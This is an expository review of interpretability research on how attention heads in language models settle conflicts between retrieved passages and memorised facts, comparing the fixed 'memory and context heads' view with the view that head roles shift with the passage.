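# Attention heads and knowledge conflicts: do findings from short prompts hold for long retrieved passages?

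## Knowledge conflicts in retrieval-augmented models and how attention heads are tested

A large language model is a neural network that extends a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. During training it learns many facts that it can later produce without help from the prompt. Given "The capital of Hungary is", a typical model continues with "Budapest". Researchers call these learned facts parametric memory because they are stored in the network's parameters, or weights. Parametric memory has gaps and goes out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy. A search system fetches documents relevant to a question and the software adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them in its answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this helps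 only if the search returns something useful and the model uses it.

Retrieved text sometimes contradicts a model's parametric memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of a model whose training ended before Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. Asked who the champions are, the model's memory supports "Argentina", while a fresh news report in the prompt supports "Spain". A user would want the model to follow the report here, but to rely on its memory if the document were forged or mistaken. Both cases are context-memory conflicts, called knowledge conflicts for short. They differ from inter-context conflicts, in which two documents in the prompt contradict each other, and from intra-memory conflicts, in which the model's answer changes when a question is rephrased, with no document involved.

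A knowledge conflict exists only if the model remembers an answer that the prompt contradicts, so experimenters have to check what it remembers. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models (two older families of open models) who wrote various books, with no false statement in the prompt, the models named none of the authors correctly. If such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, the prompt has not overridden a memory. For this reason, before adding any contradicting text, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from memory.

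### The residual stream and the attention head

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, and every layer adds two further vectors to it, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

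where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

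Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately, so information can pass from "Rome" early in a prompt to the end of the prompt only through attention. Each attention block contains several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200 in all. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's work in three steps. The head first multiplies the vector at every position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector for that position. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream. In one line, the output at position $i$ is

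$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head computes them by comparing the query vector at position $i$ with the key vector at each position $j$. A high weight on "Rome" means that the head draws mostly on that word. The formula therefore separates the weights, which determine which positions the head draws on, from the matrices $W_O W_V$, which determine what it carries over from them.

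The output of an attention block is the sum of its heads' outputs, so an experimenter can compute one head's share of an answer, or switch that head off while the rest keep running. This additivity does not make the head a natural unit of computation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known exactly, and finds that independent parts of the computation need not sit in separate heads. The task constrained only the heads' total contribution. Work on knowledge conflicts often calls a head a memory head if it raises the probability of the memorised answer during a conflict, and a context head if it raises the probability of the answer in the prompt. These labels are therefore hypotheses about individual heads, which might turn out to share the work with other heads.

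### Reading a head's contribution

Jin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The model's memory supports "Paris", but the context supports "Rome". The model computes the next word at the last position of the prompt, so anything that affects the answer has to reach the residual stream there. An attention head that attends mostly to "Rome" might add a vector that raises the logit of "Rome", while one that attends mostly to "France" might add a vector that raises the logit of "Paris".

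Head attribution is the simplest way to look for them. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, take a head's output $h$ at the last position and project it onto the unembedding vectors $u$ of the two answers:

$$d = u_{\text{Rome}} \cdot h \;-\; u_{\text{Paris}} \cdot h$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Rome", the answer in the context, and 0.5 to the logit of "Paris", the answer in the model's memory. Its logit difference is 1.5, which means it pushes the model towards the context; a negative difference would mean it pushes towards memory. Yu and colleagues computed this difference for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from the context and half from memory. The roles of heads varied between batches of prompts, but a few consistently pushed in the same direction, and these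 became the candidates.

The model rescales the residual stream just before unembedding, so the products above are not quite in units of logits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this rescaling in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, and got much the same results.

The logit lens applies the same projection to the entire residual stream after each layer, as though the model had stopped there. On the France prompt, it would show at which layer, if any, "Rome" overtakes "Paris". Fouilhé and colleagues ran it on 500 capital-city prompts per condition and measured the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities at each layer. In every model family they tried, a clear gap opened only in the second half of the network. The lens shows the layer at which an answer becomes readable but not which head put it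 there, and in early layers the readout is often nonsense.

Head attribution and the logit lens are both correlational, because they take measurements from an ordinary run without changing anything in it. Removing a head with a large contribution may have little effect if another head compensates. A head with almost no direct contribution may still matter a good deal because later heads use its output. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies contradictory worked examples in a prompt, notes that logit attribution does not guarantee causal influence, and then tests the heads in question by disabling them. Attention maps, which plot where a head's weights fall, have the same limitation.

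### Changing a head and measuring the answer

The causal tools intervene on the head and compare the answers before and after. Pruning sets the head's output to zero. (The literature also calls this knocking out, or zero ablation.) If the probability of "Rome" drops when a head is gone, the head was helping "Rome" on that prompt. Reweighting multiplies the output by a chosen factor $\alpha$ instead. A factor of 1 leaves the model as it was, 0 amounts to pruning, anything above 1 amplifies the head, and a negative factor reverses its direction. Yu and colleagues apply the factor to the value vectors, which scales the whole output by the same amount because the remaining steps are linear. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, write the effect of such an intervention as

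$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,P(y \mid x,\; do(h = \alpha h)) - P(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is whichever of the two answers is being tracked, and $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that the experimenter sets. The expectation is over a set of prompts. Both operations can change a large share of answers on short prompts.

Two teams can remove the same head and report different effects, depending on what they substitute for its normal output. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy for that reason and substituted the head's mean output over a reference set of sentences. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records a further objection, that both zeros and means put the network into states too far from any that real text produces. Activation patching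 instead uses the same head's output on a different, real prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that evaluations of circuits, the sets of components that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, are sensitive to such choices.

Removing a head can also lead researchers to underestimate its importance. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that took over copying a name only when the heads that normally did it were disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an estimate that such compensation can restore about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original head still has a measurable effect, but a much smaller one.

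Path patching is a more selective version of activation patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Ordinary patching alters everything downstream of the head. Path patching holds the other heads still. To find context heads on the France prompt, the procedure of Jin and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
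2. Run a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown word stands where "Rome" stood, and store the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more with all heads frozen at their stored outputs from step 1, except the head under test, which receives its output from step 2. Measure how far the balance between the two answers moves.

The head's score is the average movement over many such prompts:

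$$S_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})) - (\tilde P(\text{Rome}) - \tilde P(\text{Paris}))\big]$$

with $P$ from the ordinary run and $\tilde P$ from the patched one. A large positive score means that the model leaned less towards "Rome" once this one head had lost sight of the word. For memory heads the placeholder replaces "France" in both the statement and the question, which removes the cue for recalling Paris, and the two answers trade places in the formula. Jin and colleagues had first ranked heads by gradients, which estimate how sensitive the model's error is to each head's output. They turned to path patching because a gradient mixes the influence of the head in question with that of the others.

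Patching corrupted activations into a normal run, as above, tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching normal activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If two heads each bring "Rome" to the last position, and either would be enough, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so a search using the first test would miss both.

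### The test prompts

Five sets of test data supply most of the material, and they lie at very different distances from what a search system returns.

- World-capital prompts state a false capital and then ask for the capital. Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals in a single template, which gave 62,992 prompts.
- CounterFact extends the idea to many kinds of fact. Its sentences come from templates filled with subject-relation-object entries in the database Wikidata. A typical prompt is "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by", where memory supports "Apple".
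- ParaConflict, which Li and colleagues built, covers capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and the founders and headquarters of companies. Each fact comes as a clean prompt, as a substitution conflict (one false sentence) and as a coherent conflict (a fluent paragraph of about 120 tokens in support of the falsehood). The coherent version for France places the capital in Beijing and goes on to praise Beijing as the heart of the country.
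- NQ-Swap starts from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them. Its makers replaced the correct answer in the passage with another name, and a model passes if it gives the replacement.
- DRUID, from Hagström and colleagues, consists of 5,490 pairs of a claim from a fact-checking site and a piece of evidence, with up to five pieces for each claim. One piece is the site's own summary of its fact-check, and the others come from an automated web search. Human annotators marked whether each piece supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither clearly.

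About half of the evidence in DRUID takes no clear stance or is insufficient to settle the claim, a category that template data leave out. Real evidence is also longer, contains more hedging and repeats less of the claim's wording. Outright conflicts with the model's own answers are less common too. When Hagström and colleagues compared evidence that supports its claim with what Llama 3.1 8B answered unaided, the two conflicted in 97% of the CounterFact cases and 58% of the DRUID cases. DRUID still gives a model only one piece of evidence at a time, whereas a RAG system usually supplies several together.

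### The France question with five retrieved passages

A RAG system might be asked a similar question, "What is the official residence of the president of France?" The memorised answer is "the Élysée Palace". The search system returns five passages. The first is a visitor's guide to the gardens of Versailles, which is irrelevant but mentions a palace. The second explains how the French elect their president and doesn't mention the residence. The third, from a travel site, wrongly says that the president lives in the Luxembourg Palace, which is the seat of the Senate. The fourth is about railway timetables. The fifth is a news report of a state dinner that mentions in passing that presidents have lived at the Élysée since the nineteenth century.

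This is still a context-memory conflict, because the third passage contradicts the answer the model would give without any passages. It is also an inter-context conflict, because the third and fifth passages contradict each other. The prompt differs from the first one in many other ways.

| | "The capital of France is Rome" | Five retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About fifteen tokens | Several hundred tokens or more |
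| Irrelevant text | None | Two whole passages, and most sentences in the others |
| Number of sources | One statement | Five passages, one for each answer and three for neither |
| Position | The false answer comes directly before the question | The false answer sits mid-prompt, with two passages between it and the question |
| Wording | Statement and question share almost every word | Each passage has its own phrasing, and none repeats the question |
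| Answer length | One token, "Rome" or "Paris" | Several tokens, which may begin alike |

Researchers can vary some of these differences one at a time, but in real retrieved text they all change together. In separate experiments, for example, Fouilhé and colleagues insert filler of different kinds and lengths into prompts about capital cities, move the false statement within the filler, and reword the question.

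Answers of several tokens also complicate head attribution, which compares two tokens at one position. If the rival answers are "The Élysée Palace" and "The Luxembourg Palace", both begin with "The", so comparing first tokens, as Li and colleagues do and as Fouilhé and colleagues do in their logit-lens runs, gives a difference of exactly zero. One can instead compare the first words that differ, or score each whole answer by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. But a whole answer spans several positions, and a head may do something different at each of them.

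For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged a head's output over sentences built on the same template, so that a given position always held the same part of speech. This is difficult to do with retrieved passages because they have no common template.

The problem is more serious for path patching. On the short prompt, replacing "France" with a placeholder removes the cue for "Paris". Because "Paris" appears nowhere else, any support for it that disappears must have come from memory. On the long prompt, the model can copy the word "Élysée" from the fifth passage. A head that raises the probability of "Élysée" might be recalling the fact or copying it, and replacing "France" won't show which. Labeling it a "memory head" therefore requires a different test, such as a second run without the fifth passage.

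Jin and colleagues chose a simple task to control the variables, and they list irrelevant text in the context among the complications they left for later work. That choice is reasonable for an experiment, but it limits what their results can establish alone. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching results always depend on a particular distribution of prompts and don't describe a model's behaviour outside it. A head that carries "Rome" to the end of a fifteen-token prompt may not carry "Luxembourg" out of the third of five passages, and pruning it may not shift the answer in the same direction.

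## The view that fixed memory heads and context heads decide the answer

The simplest account of a knowledge conflict is that a model contains two small groups of attention heads, memory heads and context heads, which stay the same from prompt to prompt, and that the balance between them determines the answer. If so, a developer could find the heads once, using one-sentence prompts that take little compute, and then turn them up or down whenever the model reads retrieved documents. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 provided most of the evidence for this view, and several later teams set out to retest their findings.

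### One head and the world's capitals

Yu and colleagues first studied the models' behaviour, counting how often each country and city occurs in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. The more often a country occurs there, the more often the models gave its real capital despite the false statement in the prompt. Models also repeated an obscure false city such as Palikir more readily than a famous one such as Beijing. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the memorised capital more often. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated this behavioural work on 31 models in 2026 and confirmed most of it, although the effect of country frequency vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Their logit-lens runs provide no evidence about particular heads.

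The claim about heads came from the second half of the 2023 paper. Head attribution had produced a handful of candidates in Pythia-1.4b. Yu and colleagues rescaled each candidate's value vectors on the same 200 prompts and kept the heads whose rescaling changed the most answers in the intended direction. The memory head was head 7 in layer 15 (15.7), and the context head was 19.14. The researchers then applied the chosen scaling factors to all 62,992 capital prompts.

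Before any intervention, the model gave the false city from the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time. Multiplying head 15.7 by a negative number changed these shares to 86.2% and 4%. (The abstract gives 88% for the best result.) Although the intervention changed only one of 384 heads, it also flattened the effect of frequency, so the model followed the prompt about as often for well-known countries as for obscure ones. This is still the most striking single result in favour of the view.

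The other interventions did much less. Amplifying head 15.7 raised the share of real capitals from 43% to only about 50%. Amplifying the context head raised the share of false cities by 12 percentage points, and the effect of frequency remained. Yu and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, may limit how much memory an attention head can restore.

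An appendix shows that reversing one head also changed how the model opened its reply, which complicates the main result. Before the intervention, 7,961 of the model's outputs began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those went on to give the false city. A typical output before the change was the useless "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The new opening matches the prompt's first sentence word for word, which makes it easy for the model to copy the rest of that sentence. The headline figures also fit this explanation, because the share of false cities rose by 60 points while the share of real capitals fell by only 39. About 21 points of the rise therefore came from prompts on which the model had previously given neither answer. Yu and colleagues guess that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the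 prompt and copy from it, and they call for more experiments. If that guess is right, the name "memory head" describes a side effect of what the head does.

### What head 15.7 writes

To see what the head contributes in general, Yu and colleagues analysed its weights directly. The matrix $W_O W_V$, which determines what a head carries over from the positions it attends to, breaks down into a sum of simple parts by singular value decomposition:

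$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

For each $k$, the head writes the direction $u_k$ into the residual stream, scaled by $\sigma_k$ and by the incoming vector's component along $v_k$. Multiplying $u_k$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens this direction promotes most.

Many of the lists for head 15.7 are geographical. One contains "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta", another "Greece" and "Athens", and another "Philippines" and "Manila". Some have no visible theme. The context head examined for comparison showed no meaningful clusters. The paper labels that head 19.4 here but 19.14 in the scaling experiment, so the two may not be the same head. Yu and colleagues concluded that 15.7 promotes geographical information specifically, rather than encoding a general preference for the truth.

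Their next test fits that reading. They scaled the same heads by the same factors, with no further tuning, on the wider range of facts in CounterFact. The shares of memorised answers and context answers both fell, and the model produced more invalid answers. The heads may matter only for places, or the scaling factors, which the team had tuned on a single template, may have been too extreme for other prompts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, later reported that the effects of such heads vary by subject area in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B too, and more so in the larger model.

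The choice of head was also less settled than the main result suggests. With a different sample of prompts, Yu and colleagues arrived at head 11.11 instead. Rescaling it had a similar effect on the answers, but they could not interpret its output directions. They do not claim that 15.7 is the only head with this role, or that this is its only role. In their limitations section, they say that many different components can likely fill the role, depending on the task.

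### How an answer forms in GPT-2 XL

Jin and colleagues took up the question a few months later and made a much broader claim. They started with whole blocks and narrowed down to individual heads, mainly in GPT-2 XL, with a parallel analysis of GPT-J, which has about six billion parameters.

They first divided the prompt into six parts: the subject, relation and answer of the false statement ("France", "capital" and "Rome"), the subject and relation of the question, and the final token. For each part, they set the output of either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks to zero over a window of five neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Zeroing feed-forward blocks affected this probability in the early layers but hardly at all in the late ones. Zeroing attention blocks affected it in the middle and late layers, especially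 at the final token.

Next they projected each block's output at the final token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the model's eventual answer. It matched far more often for attention blocks than for feed-forward blocks, mainly between layers 24 and 48. Late attention therefore seemed to bring the answer to the end of the prompt.

To trace the route, they zeroed every head's attention weight from the final token to one part of the prompt, across a window of nine layers, so that the final token could draw nothing directly from that part. In the early to middle layers, cutting off the question's relation ("capital") lowered the probability of the original answer. A little later, cutting off the question's subject ("France") did the same. From the middle layers on, the false statement also affected the answer. When the model was going to answer "Paris", cutting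 off "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while cutting off the "France" in the false statement made it less likely. The second effect is more surprising, because the false statement doesn't mention Paris. Presumably the early layers have already added facts about France to the vector at that position.

Jin and colleagues combined these results into a three-stage account. First, the early feed-forward blocks add related information to the words of the prompt. Attention then carries the question's relation and subject to the final token. In the later layers, some attention heads bring in the answer from "France" and others from "Rome", and the conflict arises when those contributions meet in the residual stream.

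The last step was to find the heads. Their first measure was the gradient score mentioned earlier, which for a head with output $h$ is

$$I_h(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|\,h^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\partial h}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on answer $y$. They computed it once with the memorised answer as $y$ and once with the context answer, and subtracted. Heads with large differences in each direction appeared in the middle and late layers. The team labelled the top 5% on each side, which is 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, memory heads and context heads. Projected onto the vocabulary, the first group mostly produced the memorised answer and the second mostly the context answer, which a random 5% did not do. Jin and colleagues suggest that the two groups may be mutually exclusive during a conflict. Li and colleagues later disputed exactly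 this, reporting that the most influential heads can contribute to both answers at once.

The absolute value in the formula discards the sign, so a head can score highly for "Paris" whether it raises or lowers the word's probability. The projection onto the vocabulary partly makes up for this, but it is a correlational measure.

### Ranking and pruning heads with PH3

Path patching restores the sign, and Jin and colleagues built their intervention, PH3 ("Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing"), on it. PH3 uses the context score $S_c$ set out above and the corresponding memory score, $S_m$. To illustrate $S_m$, suppose the ordinary run gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Rome" 0.3, and the patched run, in which one head no longer receives information from "France", gives 0.5 and 0.4. The lead of "Paris" drops from 0.3 to 0.1, so the head scores 0.2 on that prompt.

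PH3 ranks all heads by a score and sets the lowest $k$ per cent to zero. It uses $S_c$ to make a model follow the context and $S_m$ to make it follow memory. The team chose $k$ from 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 on 200 development examples, and 5 usually worked well for conflicts, which means changing many more heads than methods that rescale a single one.

The first setting removes heads that oppose the word in the prompt. Jin and colleagues at one point call these "negative context heads". A strongly negative $S_c$ means that the model moved towards "Rome" when the head stopped receiving the word "Rome", so in the ordinary run the head's response to that word was working against it. This does not establish that the head recalls anything, so "pruning the memory heads" is not quite an accurate description. A head that simply supplied "Paris" whenever it attended to "France" would score near zero,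 because "France" is present in both runs, and PH3 could well leave it in place.

The method worked well on the prompts used to develop it. Across eight models, pruning heads to favour memory raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning heads to favour context raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, two OPT models, two larger Pythia models and two LLaMA 2 models, all from 2023 or earlier and with at most 13 billion parameters.

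Pruning was clearly better than a written instruction at making the models answer from memory. Telling them to ignore the context and use memory usually made them use it much less. GPT-2 XL's use of memory fell from 59.2% to 12.5%, and LLaMA2-13B's from 60.6% to 0.4%. Instructing a model to rely on the context, however, worked better than pruning for three of the eight models, including LLaMA2-13B, which then followed the context every time. Combining the instruction with pruning usually did best.

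### From one sentence to a paragraph

Jin and colleagues scored heads only on prompts about capitals, then pruned the same heads on other data. Three of the test sets covered other relations: a place's official language, a city's country and a country's continent. Pruning to favour memory raised the share of memorised answers, averaged over the eight models, from about 27% to 71% on languages, 37% to 55% on countries and 28% to 55% on continents. Pruning to favour context raised the average share of answers that followed the context, which was already high, but the results were uneven. On continents, OPT-1.3B followed the context 80.8% of the time before this pruning and 44.1% afterwards. Its memorised answers also almost disappeared, so more than half of its replies matched neither the context nor its memory.

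In the test most relevant to retrieved text, GPT-3.5 rewrote each false one-sentence statement about a capital as a short document, and the question stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the context before and after pruning for context.

| Model | One sentence, before | One sentence, after | Document, before | Document, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8 | 68.9 | 52.8 | 91.3 |
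| GPT-J | 62.5 | 99.3 | 56.9 | 98.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 59.5 | 97.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 59.8 | 97.8 | 53.4 | 81.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 40.3 | 76.1 | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 53.7 | 97.4 | 4.0 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 39.4 | 92.1 | 25.0 | 75.9 |
| Average | 50.3 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 69.2 |

The LLaMA2-7B results give the strongest support for fixed heads. The model almost never followed the rewritten documents, and an explicit instruction to do so did not help (2.2%). Removing heads identified on one-sentence prompts raised the figure to 73.4%. That increase is hard to explain unless at least some of those heads affect the answer with both one-sentence prompts and documents.

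In the same row, before pruning, LLaMA2-7B followed the context in 53.7% of the one-sentence prompts and 4.0% of the documents. The facts and the question were the same, so the rewriting alone lowered the rate by about 50 percentage points, more than the average effect of pruning. The theory of two fixed groups of heads does not explain what in the model responds so strongly to the form of the text. Longer text can also have the opposite effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced one-sentence conflicts with supportive paragraphs, the context answer became more likely in all 31 of their models, including the two Pythia models for which Jin and colleagues recorded a fall.

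The Pythia results are the weakest evidence that PH3 transfers to documents. In Pythia-12B, pruning heads to favour context slightly reduced the use of documents. In Pythia-6.9B, it cut memorised answers from 74.8% to 34.4%, but context answers rose by less than five points, and over a third of the replies changed to giving neither answer. Jin and colleagues nevertheless wrote that PH3 transfers well to documents, which is fair for five or six of the eight models. Li and colleagues have since retested PH3 on coherent conflicts.

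### Five retrieved passages

In one experiment with realistic retrieval, Jin and colleagues took 1,000 items from Natural Questions and gave the model the top five retrieved passages for each, making sure at least one was relevant. They measured recall, which gives credit for a correct answer inside a longer reply. The results cover three models.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
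| No intervention | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| Instruction only | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 |
| Heads chosen by gradient | 45.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| PH3, 1% of heads | 47.1 | 57.5 | 53.5 |
| PH3, 3% of heads | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| PH3, 3%, with instruction | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| PH3, 5% of heads | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 |

The paper's reported average improvement of 6.2 points is for PH3 combined with the instruction. Pruning alone added 4.8 points on average and the instruction alone 2.4. Both the size of the gain and the best setting differ from those on short prompts. Removing 5% of heads, the usual choice for capitals, lost nearly half of the benefit here.

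The gain is still evidence that it mattered which heads the team pruned. Pruning heads located with one-sentence statements about capitals improved answers to ordinary search queries over five passages, while pruning heads chosen by the gradient score made almost no difference.

### Newer support from question answering

The view has a stronger modern defence than either of the original papers. Kahardipraja, Achtiba and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for heads with question-answering passages from the start, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their tool is a form of relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the answer and distributes credit for it backwards through the network until every head has a share. They compared each head's credit in two settings:

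$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

In the open-book setting, the model gets an NQ-Swap passage with a false answer and repeats that answer. In the closed-book setting, it gets only the question and answers correctly from memory. $R_h$ is head $h$'s total positive credit. The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are the "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are the "parametric heads".

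Removing as few as 20 heads from the relevant group cut Llama 3.1's recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting, while removing random heads had little effect. The heads were selected using only NQ-Swap, but removing them also worsened answers on TriviaQA, a separate trivia dataset. Removing parametric heads had little effect when the model had a passage to read, and slightly increased its use of the passage when the passage was false, as the two-group view predicts.

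A transplant experiment gives the most direct evidence that some heads carry remembered facts. The team recorded the outputs of parametric heads while the model processed a fact about one person, such as a birthplace, and inserted them while the model answered a question about someone unrelated. The answers then included the first person's details, and recall of those details was about 30 points higher than with randomly chosen heads, averaged over the three models.

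Removing the in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, which involve no passage, and this fits the two-group picture poorly. Kahardipraja and colleagues traced the effect to a subgroup of heads that carry the question itself. When they inserted those heads' outputs into a biography with no question attached, the models answered the missing question. A head can therefore be necessary for using a passage but play no part in choosing between passage and memory. The scoring method can also miss heads that affect the answer. It counts only positive credit, so a head that works by lowering an answer's probability gets no credit for doing so. A head that contributes equally in both settings falls in the middle of the ranking and gets no label.

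### Are the heads universal?

Jin and colleagues concluded from the transfer tests that PH3 finds "universal memory and context heads" rather than heads specific to one relation, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim.

All four relations in their controlled tests (capitals, official languages, countries and continents) concern places. A geographical head like 15.7 could cover all of them, so success on all four can't distinguish a universal head from a geographical one. Yu and colleagues had already seen their heads fail on broader material.

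Natural Questions is broader, but there the team measured only answers. They did not score any heads on the five-passage prompts, so the experiment does not show which heads were active or whether a fresh search would have picked the same ones. Pruning may have helped because the pruned heads play the same part in both kinds of prompt. Alternatively, those heads may lower the probability of any word already in the prompt, in which case removing them would help a model quote a passage whether or not it contradicts memory. This second explanation is plausible because the team did not describe filtering the 1,000 questions for conflicts, so some of the improvement may come from questions the model could not answer from memory. Hagström and colleagues, among others, have since tried head interventions on fact-checking and question-answering data.

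The original paper also shows a hint of instability. When the prompt contained a true statement alongside the false one, GPT-2 XL took the memorised answer from a different place in the text.

Jin and colleagues left irrelevant text for later work, and they also acknowledged that they had not measured what else the model lost when they removed its heads. They note that the same heads might help connect distant parts of a text. Losing that ability would hardly show on a fifteen-token prompt, but it might make it harder for a model to find one sentence in five passages.

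## The view that a head's role depends on the passage it reads

Li and colleagues propose that the roles of memory heads and context heads change with the prompt. If the roles were fixed, rewriting a false sentence as a document should change a model's answers less than it does. In their account, the most influential heads contribute to both the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt, and the input determines which contribution is larger. They call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, or CP superposition. The term extends an older idea in interpretability research, that a network can store several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

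This view covers two claims that need different evidence: that a head can push towards both the answer from memory and the answer from the context on a single prompt, and that a head can favour memory on one prompt and the context on another. Li and colleagues' experiments on real models mainly test whether a head's preference changes between prompts. Their clearest example of a head pushing towards both answers at once comes from a small theoretical model.

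### Removing whole layers

The first experiment used Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, and only capital cities that the model named correctly when nothing contradicted them. In each layer, Li and colleagues set the output of the attention block, the feed-forward block or both to zero and measured the change in the probability of the true capital. They did this for the three forms of prompt in ParaConflict: clean prompts, substitution conflicts and coherent conflicts.

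On clean prompts, nearly every removal made the true capital less likely. In substitution conflicts, some removals made it more likely and others made it less likely. In coherent conflicts, nearly every removal made it more likely. Removal made the true capital more likely in all three cases for only six of the 26 attention blocks, one of the 26 feed-forward blocks and none of the whole layers.

These counts probably overstate how much the components change their behaviour. On clean prompts the model already gives the true capital, so removing a component has more room to lower that answer's probability than to raise it. In coherent conflicts the true capital starts with a probability of about 0.03, so it can hardly fall. Any damage that makes the model less certain of its usual answer would tend to produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found, even in a layer with no particular role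 in the conflict. The results for the six attention blocks are more informative, because removing them helped memory even on clean prompts, where the true capital's probability had little room to rise.

### Four heads, first with a sentence and then with a paragraph

The test on individual heads is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues removed Gemma's heads one at a time in substitution conflicts about capitals and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the false capital. They then removed each of the top four heads separately in coherent conflicts. The table shows the changes in probability.

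| Head removed | False capital, one sentence | False capital, paragraph | True capital, one sentence | True capital, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

With one-sentence prompts, the model followed the false statement more readily without any one of these heads, so all four were acting as memory heads. With paragraphs, heads 8.0 and 15.6 still acted that way, though more weakly. Heads 9.3 and 13.5 reversed. Removing 9.3 made the false capital 17 percentage points less likely, which means that the head had been supporting it. (The labels are easy to confuse here. The paper calls the four "context heads", but Li and colleagues call them "memory heads" on their conference poster, which fits their effect on one-sentence prompts.)

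Some shrinkage was to be expected, because heads picked for their large effects on one set of prompts usually have smaller effects on another. That could explain the figures of 8.0 and 15.6, but not the change from a rise of 0.13 to a fall of 0.17. Pruning head 9.3 to make Gemma follow its documents would have the opposite effect on these paragraphs.

The evidence still covers only four heads in one small model, tested on one relation, and the table doesn't show how much the effects varied between prompts. The coherent conflicts about capitals also all use the same paragraph, a template written by GPT-4o into which the researchers inserted each country and false capital. The reversal might therefore depend on something particular to that text.

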